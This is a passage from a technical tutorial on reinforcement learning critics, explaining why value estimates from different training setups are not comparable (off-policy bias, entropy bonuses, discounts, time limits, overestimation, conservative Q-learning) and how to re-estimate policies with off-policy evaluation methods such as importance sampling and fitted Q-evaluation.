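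Language-model training has a similar problem when one set of machines writes answers while another updates the model. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary value estimates describe the older model that wrote the answers, and that correcting how much each token counts in the policy update doesn't change this. Its method clips the ratio from below as well as above, and the fixed point is the value of a policy proportional to μ times the clipped ratio. In the example, clipping to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives weights of 0.72 for right and 0.12 for left, and B is worth 1.4, still close to μ's value of 1. A narrow interval around 1 keeps the estimate near the old policy, though in practice two recent versions of a model should differ much less than μ and π do here.

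### The mixture that Peng's Q(λ) evaluates

Peng's Q(λ) is a multi-step form of Q-learning. At each later step it gives weight λ to what happened next in the data and weight 1 − λ to the highest current estimate:

G = r + γ[(1 − λ) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + λG′]

G′ is the same quantity calculated one step later. The update is Q-learning at λ = 0 and Monte Carlo at λ = 1.

Kozuno and colleagues proved that, with a fixed μ and exact updates, the estimates converge to the Q-values of the mixture λμ + (1 − λ)π†. At every step, this mixture follows μ with probability λ and π† otherwise, where π† is the policy that maximizes the mixture's value. In the example, π† always goes left, so at λ = 0.5 entering is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

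In longer tasks, the mixture's value generally differs from an average of Q^μ and Q*, as it did in the ten-state takeover example. This counts against an earlier conjecture that the limit would be some hybrid of the two.

A larger λ makes the estimates converge faster, but to a limit further from the optimal values. Each round of exact updates multiplies the distance to the limit by at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). At γ = 0.99, reducing that distance to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 460 rounds with λ = 0 and 48 with λ = 0.9. In the undiscounted example, however, the estimate for entering would be 1.9 at λ = 0.9, far below the optimal 10.

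Kozuno and colleagues also give a condition under which the bias disappears. After each round, the new behaviour policy must be a mixture of the old one and the greedy policy, with a weight of at least 1 − λ on the greedy policy. Exact updates then lead to an optimal policy. They suspect that the minimum weight is unnecessary but have not proved it. Neither data from a fixed rule policy nor a log that has stopped growing can meet the condition.

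In a test on a branching task, the best reward, 1, lay at the far left of a tree and a reward of 0.5 at the far right. The behaviour policy μ went right 70 per cent of the time. In trees of moderate depth, Retrace and one-step learning found the better reward, and Peng's Q(λ) at λ = 1 did worse because of its bias. In the deepest trees, Peng's Q(λ) was the only method that learned to collect even the smaller reward.

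*Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) generalises the result to a λ that depends on the action. Watkins' Q(λ), an older method, sets λ to zero after every non-greedy action and keeps Q* as its fixed point. Daley's method reduces λ after such actions without setting it to zero. With λ = 1 for greedy actions and 0.5 for others, entering is worth 5.5 in the example, compared with 10 under Watkins' rule and 1 under Peng's at λ = 1. In a 19-state random walk, an intermediate setting learned fastest over the first 500 steps. Daley deliberately stopped there because a longer run would have favoured Watkins' rule, which has no lasting bias.

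If two critics converge to the values of different policies, rescaling cannot make their estimates comparable. A Q-value combines the results of all later decisions into one number, so we can't recompute it for another policy even if we know μ, π and every clipping constant. At the last decision before an episode ends, no later decisions are involved, so we can average the action values again using π's probabilities. For any earlier decision, we need to re-estimate the values under the intended policy.

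### Entropy bonuses

Some rules change the reward. Maximum-entropy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus at each step for acting unpredictably, which encourages the agent to keep exploring. The bonus is a weight times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. Entropy is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and about 1.1 nats for one that picks among three actions with equal probability.

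The resulting soft Q-value is the ordinary Q-value plus the discounted bonuses from the next state onwards. With a weight of 0.2, one nat per step and γ = 0.99, a task that never ends adds:

0.2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.2 × 99 = 19.8

If a deterministic rule policy and a randomising learned policy collected the same rewards, a soft critic's value estimate for the learned policy would still be 19.8 higher than an ordinary critic's estimate for the rule policy.

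If the entropy is constant, subtracting 19.8 corrects the estimate after training. Usually the entropy varies from state to state, and the correction requires further estimation. One way is to train a second critic on the entropy bonuses alone, for the same policy and discount, and subtract its output. It is often simpler to evaluate the fixed policy again with the original reward. All of these methods estimate the value of the randomising policy. A deployed version that always takes the most likely action is a different policy and needs its own estimate.

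Training code can include an entropy bonus that the value estimates leave out. Espeholt and colleagues add the bonus to the policy update but not to the V-trace target. It still affects what the policy does, but the critic's estimates contain no entropy term to subtract.

### Different discounts

With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95. Multiplying each value by its 1 − γ turns both into 1, the average reward per step. When the reward is constant, this rescaling can be done after training and fully corrects the mismatch caused by different discount factors.

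It does not work when rewards arrive at different times. Take a choice between 10 now and 20 after 20 steps:

| Discount | 10 now | 20 after 20 steps | Better choice | Both values × (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 16.4 | Wait | 0.10 and 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 7.2 | Take 10 now | 0.50 and 0.36 |

Rescaling multiplies both options in a row by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. The preference switches at a discount of about 0.966, where a delay of 20 steps halves the value of a reward.

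Converting a Q-value from one discount to another requires the timing of the rewards, which the Q-value does not contain. At γ = 0.95, a value of 10 could come from a reward of 10 now or a reward of 27.9 after 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, those same rewards are worth 10 and 22.8. Unless the timing is known, the critic has to be re-estimated with the intended discount. For the behaviour policy, this can be as easy as adding up the logged rewards again with that discount, if the log contains whole episodes.

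This mismatch can occur inside a single network. Zahavy and colleagues trained agents with several value outputs, each with its own discount that the algorithm adjusted during training. The extra outputs helped the network learn useful features, but their values are not on a common scale.

### Time limits treated as endings

Simulators often stop a run after a fixed number of steps for convenience, even though the task would continue. If the program treats the cutoff as a true ending, it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero.

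Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the discount is 0.99 and the simulator stops after 100 steps. The true value is 100 at every step, but the return observed from the start is 63. If the critic's inputs are the same at every step, with no clock, its estimate also depends on the update rule. Monte Carlo averages the returns from all 100 steps, including the short ones near the cutoff, and converges to 37. One-step bootstrapping treats one transition in every 100 as terminal, so its fixed point satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives 50.

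If each step instead gives a reward of −1, the critic overestimates the value, giving −50 when the true value is −100. The same error can therefore favour different policies depending on whether a task's rewards are positive or negative.

The remedy is to bootstrap from the last state when a time limit cuts the run short and to use zero only when the task has ended. Daley makes this distinction when calculating Peng's returns. In the example, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives the correct value of 100. When the deadline is part of the task, as in the office study where each run stopped at 18:00, zero is the right value at the end, and the critic's inputs should include the time left.

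If a critic was trained to treat time-limit cutoffs as true terminal states, its values generally need to be re-estimated, because the error in each state depends on how often runs were cut off soon after it. The old data can be reused if they include the final state of each run and mark which runs hit the limit. If that mark is missing, a run whose length exactly equals the limit was probably cut off.

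## Checking the errors in each estimate

A trained critic's estimates usually differ from its fixed point. The errors are often biased in one direction, which depends on the training method. Two critics can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order even when both have the right fixed points.

### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

Suppose a state has ten actions, each worth exactly 0, and a critic estimates each one with an independent, standard normal error. Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning bootstraps from the highest of the ten, which averages about 1.54. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Thrun and Schwartz with identifying this maximisation bias in 1993.

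Bootstrapping compounds the bias. If every state had ten such actions and the noise never shrank, the average overestimate m at γ = 0.99 would satisfy m = 0.99(m + 1.54), so m would be about 152.

A critic that evaluates a fixed rule policy bootstraps from the action the rule prescribes, not from the maximum over actions. The rule doesn't depend on the estimates, so the errors average zero. If the rule policy and the learned policy were both worth 0, the learned policy's estimate would be 1.54 higher after a single bootstrapping step. Training a separate network to choose the actions that the critic rates highest has much the same effect as taking the maximum. Freezing the learned policy and evaluating it again on fresh data removes this upward bias, because the new errors didn't influence the policy's choices.

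The bias is largest when actions are nearly tied. At B in the two-state example, left is worth 10 and right is worth 0. If both estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, the expected maximum is 10.25, only 0.25 too high. Two equally good actions with the same noise would give a bias of 2.8. More actions increase the bias, and more data reduce it. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the expected overestimate for a task with one choice among k actions whose rewards share the same normal distribution. After n episodes, the bound is of order σ√(k log k / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

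Underestimates spread less easily than overestimates because the maximum tends not to select them. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives a separate bound for each kind of error, with the tighter bound for underestimates. These are upper bounds, so an individual training run may not overestimate.

### Double and clipped double Q-learning

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates with roughly independent errors, and uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the ten-action example, the action that looks best in one set has an expected estimate of 0 in the other, so the bias disappears.

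When actions differ in value, double Q-learning underestimates the maximum. At B, left is worth 10 and right is worth 0. With the same standard deviation of 5, the estimates used to pick the action rank the right action higher about 8 per cent of the time. The other set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 9.2, which is further from the true maximum of 10 than the ordinary maximum's average of 10.25.

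However, 9.2 is also what an agent would earn on average if it acted on the set that picks the action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation relative to this kind of value, the true value of the policy that always takes the critic's highest-rated action. By that standard, 9.2 is correct and 10.25 is about 1 too high. Double DQN, a neural-network version of Double Q-learning, picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two networks share some errors, so this removes only part of the bias.

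Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and bootstraps from the lower of their estimates. The table shows the average error in the next state's value when every action is worth 0 and the critics have independent, standard normal errors. The learned policy picks, from ten actions, the one with the highest estimate from one critic.

| Method | Learned policy | Fixed rule policy |
|---|---|---|
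| Ordinary | +1.54 | 0 |
| Double | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped double | −0.05 | −0.56 |

Clipping almost cancels the learned policy's bias but gives the rule policy a negative bias. The comparison therefore still favors the learned policy by about half a point, even though both critics use the same method. In practice, the two clipped critics usually learn from the same data and share some errors, which brings the bottom row closer to the top row.

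Later methods are designed to reduce the noise or limit the underestimation. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) lists several, including one that averages Q-functions and one that adds a second value estimator to double Q-learning.

### Actions absent from the data

Training on a fixed log, known as offline reinforcement learning, introduces another error. The network has to extrapolate to estimate the values of actions that never appear in the log. During live training, an agent that overvalues an action will try it and receive a lower reward than it predicted. With a fixed log, the maximum can keep selecting the overvalued action because there is no new reward to correct the estimate.

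If the rule policy collected the log, its critic rarely uses extrapolated values, because the log contains the actions that the rule policy takes next. The learned policy's critic uses them wherever the two policies choose different actions.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method, CQL, that lowers such values on purpose. It adds a penalty to the squared bootstrapping error:

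Penalty = α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions)

The penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of logged actions. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the bootstrapping error term limits how far the values of logged actions can shift, so with a suitable weight α, the penalty mostly lowers the values of actions outside the data.

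If the Q-values are stored in a table and the loss is this penalty plus half the squared bootstrapping error, each Q-value settles at its target minus α(π/μ − 1), where π and μ are the probabilities of that action under the target and behaviour policies. In state B, μ goes left with probability 0.1 and π with probability 0.9. With α = 1, the estimate for left falls from 10 to 2, and the estimate for right rises from 0 to 0.9. The estimated value of B under π is then 1.9, although the true value is 9. The estimate for right is too high, which is possible because CQL's guarantee covers the policy's average value and not each Q-value.

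If the target policy is μ itself, the penalty is zero and B keeps its correct value of 1. The true difference between the two policies at B is 8, but the CQL estimates differ by only 0.9. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the gap between CQL's value and the true one measures how far the policy departs from the data. CQL therefore tends to put a learned policy at a disadvantage, whereas maximisation bias favours it.

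### Cal-QL

Underestimates can also damage a policy when live training follows offline training. Suppose the policy's current action is worth 10, but a conservative critic estimates its value at 2. While exploring, the agent tries another action, which is worth 5. Real returns raise the estimate for that action toward 5, and the policy switches to it even though it is worse.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found this "unlearning" in CQL. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the success rate fell when live training began, and it recovered as the Q-values rose to their true range. Their remedy is to require the critic to value the learned policy at least as highly as a reference policy μ in every logged state:

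average of Q(s, a) over π's actions ≥ V^μ(s)

The behaviour policy usually serves as the reference, because the returns in the log give estimates of its value without bootstrapping. The change to CQL takes one line of code, which replaces Q(s, a) with max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) in the part of the penalty that lowers values. The penalty then stops pushing an estimate down once it reaches the reference policy's value, V^μ(s). If the reference policy were worth 6 in the example above, the critic would value the current action at 6 or more, and the action worth 5 would no longer look better. An action worth 7 could still look better, so a reference policy with a higher value protects against more of these errors.

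The theoretical analysis splits the return lost in each round of live training into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V^π)

Conservatism keeps the overestimate (max Q − V^π) small but can make the shortfall (V* − max Q) very large. The constraint limits the shortfall to at most V* − V^μ.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on eleven simulated tasks: four mazes, three kitchen tasks, three robotic-hand tasks, and one pick-and-place task using camera images. The table shows averages over all eleven for Cal-QL, CQL and IQL. IQL is an offline method that avoids evaluating actions outside the data. Scores are out of 100, and regret measures the shortfall over all of live training, where 1 is the worst possible.

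| Method | Score before live training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL differed most from CQL on a task that involves turning a pen in the hand, where CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a separate maze experiment, the benefit depended on the data. When the data came from a scripted controller that always walked from one fixed start to one fixed goal, CQL's values were far too low, and its performance dropped and did not recover. Cal-QL had no such drop. With a diverse dataset, the two methods performed about equally, and the constraint almost never took effect.

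Later results for Cal-QL are more mixed. *FORCE* (2026) uses Cal-QL as the first stage of training for robot models, but *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that policies trained with Cal-QL ended up worse than those based on IQL in every environment it tested. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that unlearning can still happen with Cal-QL. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that Cal-QL's Q-values usually move far from their offline values during live training.

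The scale of the values may be only part of the problem. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) enlarged the offline dataset until it was sufficient for learning optimal policies, but live training still quickly undid what the agents had learned. They suspect that low-reward regions separate the offline solution from the one live training reaches, and they had more success by changing how the critic's values vary across actions.

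*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im et al., 2026) removed the offline data once live training began, whereas Cal-QL normally continues to train on them. In this setting, adjusting the strength of Cal-QL's penalty reduced the early collapse on two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. Keeping the critic close to its offline version didn't prevent the collapse, and three diagnostics based on Q-values didn't reliably predict it. Keeping the policy close to its offline version at first, then gradually relaxing this constraint, substantially reduced the collapse.

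Cal-QL's constraint pushes the learned policy's estimated value up to at least that of the behaviour policy, even if the learned policy is worse. So if the rule policy collected the data, a higher value for the learned policy from a Cal-QL critic is not evidence that the learned policy is better.

### Low Bellman error and inaccurate values

A log doesn't contain the true Q-values, so developers often check the Bellman error instead. This is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

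Bellman error = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The value error is Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a), the estimate minus the true value under π. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) shows that the Bellman error equals the value error at the current step minus γ times the average value error at the next step, so value errors with the same sign at both steps offset each other in the Bellman error.

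Two critics can have the same expected absolute Bellman error even when one is a hundred times less accurate. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic that is wrong by 1 everywhere, with the sign chosen at random each time, also has an expected absolute Bellman error of 1, because its next-step errors average zero.

Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose a log from the two-state task contains the step from A to B but never shows the agent going left. A critic for the learned policy, which goes left, could value both enter and left at 500, or both at any other number, and the Bellman error for enter would be zero. The log contains no reward for left that could reveal the mistake.

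Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a lower Bellman error means more accurate values on five simulated robots, using an expert target policy and data from increasingly noisy versions of it. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the critic to targets from an earlier copy of itself. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, direct minimisation gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its value estimates were off by 63 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 but a value error of only 10 per cent.

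When the data came from the target policy itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same method. It can therefore help track one critic's progress, but it can't rank critics from different methods.

Other checks against a bootstrapped target have a similar weakness. In language-model training, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) measured the share of the variation in such a target that a critic explained. This share quickly approached 100 per cent because the target contained the critic's own earlier estimates, even though training remained unstable. Measuring against the observed final reward gave a more reasonable figure.

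### Comparing predictions with observed returns

The most direct test is to run the policy and compare its returns with the critic's predictions. If a simulator can return to a chosen state, we can start many runs there, force the first action if we're testing a Q-value, and let the target policy act from then on. The average return estimates the true value. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses this method for language models, generating several continuations of the same partial answer. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average return is the success rate.

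The returns used to check a critic must match what it is meant to predict, including any entropy bonus. They also have sampling error. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 100 independent runs has a standard error of 0.5, so a gap of 0.3 between the prediction and the average could be due to sampling error alone.

With predictions for many states, we can group states with similar predictions and plot each group's average return against its average prediction. A well-calibrated critic's points lie along the diagonal. Each policy needs its own plot, because opposite errors can cancel in a combined one. Suppose both critics predict 8 for a set of states, but the rule policy earns an average of 10 there and the learned policy earns 6. With equal numbers of runs from each policy, the combined average return is 8, which matches the predictions. Separate plots show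 that the rule policy's critic is 2 too low and the learned policy's critic is 2 too high.

If the points lie along some other line or curve, we can use it to correct the predictions. For example, if the learned policy's returns average 0.8 times the prediction minus 1, we correct a prediction of 10 to 7. We should fit the correction on one set of runs and check it on another. An increasing correction like this one keeps the order of one critic's predictions, but separate corrections for two critics can change which policy looks better.

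A critic can be well calibrated and still be of little use. If it predicts the policy's average return in every state, its calibration plot is a single point on the diagonal, but its predictions don't distinguish good states from bad ones, and rescaling the predictions can't add that information.

### Calibrating with one-step data

Running the target policy can be expensive or unsafe. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single steps from another policy's log. They group states by predicted value and require the average prediction in each group to match its average bootstrapping target under the target policy:

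v(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)] over all states with the same prediction as s

An analyst can adjust the targets to the target policy by reweighting the logged actions, modelling the outcomes, or doing both. To correct a critic, the method replaces each group's prediction with its average target, recalculates the targets using the new predictions, and repeats with the same groups. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the groups with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the data.

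The value error is provably at most a constant times the sum of the calibration error and the smallest error that any remapping of the original predictions could achieve. The constant is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, so the value error can be large even when the calibration error is small. For example, at γ = 0.99, a critic whose estimates are 100 too high everywhere has a calibration error of only 1.

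In simulations, the correction helped most when the critic ranked states well but had the wrong scale. After the rewards changed, recalibrating an old critic on 100 recent transitions cut its mean squared value error by 37 per cent. The gains were smaller on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in tests of eleven target policies across 20 random splits of the data. The recommended version cut the calibration error by about 21 per cent, but cut the error in the policies' estimated overall values by only about 2 per cent. Poor coverage also makes the reweighted targets unstable.

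*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The predictor estimates the probability of success throughout each attempt. Its score is a sequential Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability at a given time and the final outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the only reward is the final outcome, the policy's value function minimises this score.

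Because of this result, the predictor can learn by bootstrapping. Each prediction moves toward the next one, and the last moves toward the outcome. The predictor can use the robot model's internal features or only the probabilities that model assigns to its actions.

The experiments covered four robot models in simulation and on two real robots, with 21 splits of the tasks into training and test sets. On unseen tasks for one real robot, a predictor that used only action probabilities scored 0.192 with bootstrapping and 0.344 when trained directly on final outcomes. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent would score 0.25. In simulation, the same comparison for the same robot model gave 0.197 with bootstrapping and 0.206 without it, and bootstrapping did slightly worse in some other settings.

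The predictor can also help choose actions. At each step in a simulation of three unseen tasks, the robot took whichever of ten possible actions had the highest predicted success. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time with the bootstrapped predictor and 50 per cent with the one trained on outcomes, and both beat the unmodified robot model. But a predictor trained in simulation scored 0.413 on the real robot, much worse than always guessing 50 per cent, so predictors need a new calibration check when the environment changes.

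## Re-estimating both policies from the same data

Rescaling rarely makes two training critics comparable, so the main remedy is to set them aside, freeze both policies, and re-estimate each policy's value with off-policy evaluation (OPE), using the same reward, discount, horizon, logged dataset and method for both.

The evaluation needs episodes that neither policy was trained on. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some standard estimators are unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the episodes used to evaluate it. Evaluating a policy on its own training data would also bring back the upward bias that fresh data removes.

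In the two-state example, the rule policy exits at A for a reward of 6, and the learned policy enters and goes left at B for 10. Suppose the log comes from a third policy, which picks each available action with probability one half. Of the 100 logged episodes, 50 exit at A, 25 enter and go left, and 25 enter and go right.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each logged episode a weight that reflects how much more or less likely the episode would be under the target policy. The weight is the product of the ratios for all the actions in the episode:

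w = π(a₀ | s₀)/μ(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × …

Estimate = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Here G is the episode's return and n is the number of episodes. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and we don't need to know them.

| Episode | Count | Return | Weight, rule policy | Weight, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 50 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Enter, left | 25 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
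| Enter, right | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour policy exits half the time and the rule policy always does, so an exit has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The learned policy's path has a probability of 0.25 in the log and therefore a weight of 4. The estimates are:

Rule policy: 50 × 2 × 6 / 100 = 6

Learned policy: 25 × 4 × 10 / 100 = 10

Both estimates are correct, but the one for the rule policy is more precise. For the rule policy, each episode contributes 12 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 6, so the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.6. For the learned policy, each episode contributes 40 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 17.3 and a standard error of 1.73. The two estimates use the same episodes, so the standard error of their difference needs a separate calculation.

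We can also estimate Q-values from the same log. For each action, we keep only the episodes that contain it and leave that action's ratio out of the weight, because a Q-value takes the first action as given. Of the 50 episodes that enter, the 25 that go left have a weight of 2 under the learned policy, so its Q-value for entering is 25 × 2 × 10 / 50 = 10. Under the rule policy, the 25 that go right have a weight of 2, and the Q-value is 0. Both estimates use the same 50 episodes and match the values of enter in the original table.

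*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) shows how to use importance sampling to evaluate one policy from data collected under another. The method requires a "soft" behaviour policy, which gives every action in every state a non-zero probability. Evaluating a particular policy only requires that the behaviour policy give a non-zero probability to every action that policy might take. With that coverage and the correct probabilities, the estimate is unbiased.

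If nobody recorded the probabilities, we have to estimate them from the log, and *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that the value estimate may then be biased. Suppose the behaviour policy actually went left at B 40 per cent of the time, but we assume 50. About 20 episodes would follow the learned policy's path instead of 25, and a weight of 4 would give an estimate of 8 instead of 10. We can detect the mistake from the average weight, which should be close to 1, as it is for both policies in the table, but here would be 0.8.

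### Per-decision and weighted versions

Later actions cannot affect a reward that the agent has already received. Per-decision importance sampling therefore multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

Estimate for one episode = w₀r₀ + γw₀:₁r₁ + γ²w₀:₂r₂ + …

w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios from the first action to the action at step t. In the two-state example, all rewards come at the end, so the per-decision version and ordinary importance sampling give the same estimate. If entering earned 4 immediately and then going left earned 6, the learned policy's return would still be 10. Ordinary importance sampling would multiply both rewards by 4, while the per-decision version would multiply the first by 2 and the second by 4. The per-decision version would also use the first reward from episodes that later go right. The standard error would fall from 1.73 to 1.31, and the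 estimate would still be unbiased.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

Estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If only 20 of the 100 episodes had followed the learned policy's path, ordinary importance sampling would give 8. The weighted version would give 800/80 = 10, because it averages the returns of the matching episodes. If left paid 20 or 0 with equal probability, the standard error would be about 2 for the weighted estimate and 2.65 for the ordinary one.

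The weighted estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the data grow. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, whatever the target policy. In the earlier example, where μ goes left at B with probability 0.1 and π with probability 0.9, a weighted estimate from one visit to B averages 1, which is μ's value, although π's value is 9.

Ordinary importance sampling can also give impossible values. If one of the first two episodes enters and goes left, the estimate for the learned policy is 4 × 10 / 2 = 20, twice the largest reward in the task. A weighted average always stays within the range of the observed returns, so a bad estimate no longer stands out as impossible. Jiang and Li report that the weighted per-decision version is considered the most practical of these estimators.

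### Effective sample size and long episodes

A few large weights can dominate an estimate based on thousands of episodes. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size of the 100-episode log is 50 for the rule policy and 25 for the learned policy. The log is therefore roughly as informative about the learned policy as 25 episodes collected by running that policy.

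The effective sample size shrinks quickly as episodes get longer, because every decision adds another ratio to the product. The table shows the expected effective sample size of a large log, as a share of its episodes, when the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step.

| Decisions per episode | Target always picks the same action | Target picks it 60 per cent of the time |
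|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 50 | Below 0.001% | 14% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 2% |

Even a target policy close to the behaviour policy has almost no usable data left after 100 decisions. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) notes that the variance can be infinite in tasks that never end. This can happen even if each logged episode is complete.

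The usual standard error can be small even when the data barely cover the target policy. Suppose the target policy always picks the same action for ten steps, and the behaviour policy picks that action half the time. Each logged episode then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the target policy, and there is a 91 per cent chance that none of 100 episodes does. If none does, every weight is 0, and ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.

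A high effective sample size does not prove good coverage. Suppose the logging policy always goes right at B and the target policy goes left half the time. Each logged visit to B then has a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of visits. The average weight of 0.5 shows that half of the target policy's behaviour is missing from the log. It also helps to check how much of the total weight comes from the few most heavily weighted episodes, and how often the log contains the target policy's action in each important group of states.

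### Occupancy ratios

The weights grow with the horizon because they compare entire paths. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, instead compared how often two policies visit each state. Later methods estimate the occupancy ratio:

w(s, a) = share of discounted time π spends in (s, a) / share of the logged samples in (s, a)

V^π = [1/(1 − γ)] × average of w(s, a) r over the log

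Suppose an environment has ten rooms in a row, each with a red and a blue door that both lead onward. The behaviour policy chooses doors at random, and the target policy always takes the red one. The only reward is 1, for taking the red door in the last room. Per-decision importance sampling weights this reward by 1,024 if all ten doors taken were red, and by 0 otherwise. With 100 episodes, the estimate has a standard error of 3.2, while the true value is 1. But every episode reaches the last room, where the behaviour policy takes the red door half the time and the target policy always does, so the occupancy ratio for that door is 2. Weighting the reward by this ratio instead reduces the standard error to 0.1.

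This works because the room number fully describes the state. If the prize depended on all ten doors, the state would have to include the earlier choices, and the occupancy ratio would again be 1,024. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) describes the general result. When the future can depend on the whole history, the smallest achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the horizon. In a Markov process, it grows at most with the square of the horizon if rewards and occupancy ratios stay bounded. If the transition probabilities also stay the same over time, one long run can be enough for a consistent estimate.

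We have to estimate the occupancy ratios even if we know the behaviour policy's probabilities, because the ratios also depend on the environment. The estimation uses a balance condition, which in an undiscounted episodic task requires the weighted number of arrivals in a state to equal the weighted number of departures. In the 100-episode log, the learned policy's ratios are 2 for entering and 4 for going left, which gives 50 × 2 = 100 weighted arrivals at B and 25 × 4 = 100 weighted departures. If a model estimated the ratio for left as 3, there would be only 75 weighted departures, and the value estimate would be 7.5.

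With many states, we can't check the balance separately in each one. Many methods instead choose the ratios that minimise the worst imbalance over a set of test functions, so they can miss an imbalance that none of those functions detects. There are also no observed ratios to compare with the estimates, so there is no standard held-out loss. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) identify this as an obstacle to tuning the models and deciding when to stop training in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

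Their partial remedy extends the Bellman calibration described earlier from value predictions to fitted ratios. It can correct the scale of the ratios but not the order of samples that the model ranked wrongly. Poor coverage also remains a problem, because the true ratios are then large where there are few data to estimate them.

An occupancy ratio depends on the policy, the environment and the discount but not on the reward. So once we have a good estimate of it, we can evaluate the same policy under several reward functions without refitting anything.

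### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses regression instead of weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a variation on an older method for finding an optimal policy. For each policy we want to evaluate, the steps are:

1. Start with any Q-function, Q₀.
2. For each logged transition, calculate the target r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′), or just r if the episode ended.
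3. Fit a new function Qₖ that predicts these targets from the logged states and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, then average the final Q-values over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

In the two-state example, re-estimation repeats the earlier backward calculation with logged transitions in place of known rewards. Starting from zeros, two rounds give state A a value of 6 under the rule policy and 10 under the learned policy. The target never takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so the learned policy gets no advantage from maximisation bias.

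FQE can also combine parts of different episodes. Suppose left gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, and the log contains another 50 lefts from episodes that started in B. Importance sampling for episodes starting in A can use only the original 25 lefts, so its standard error is about 2, while FQE uses all 75 and has a standard error of about 1.15.

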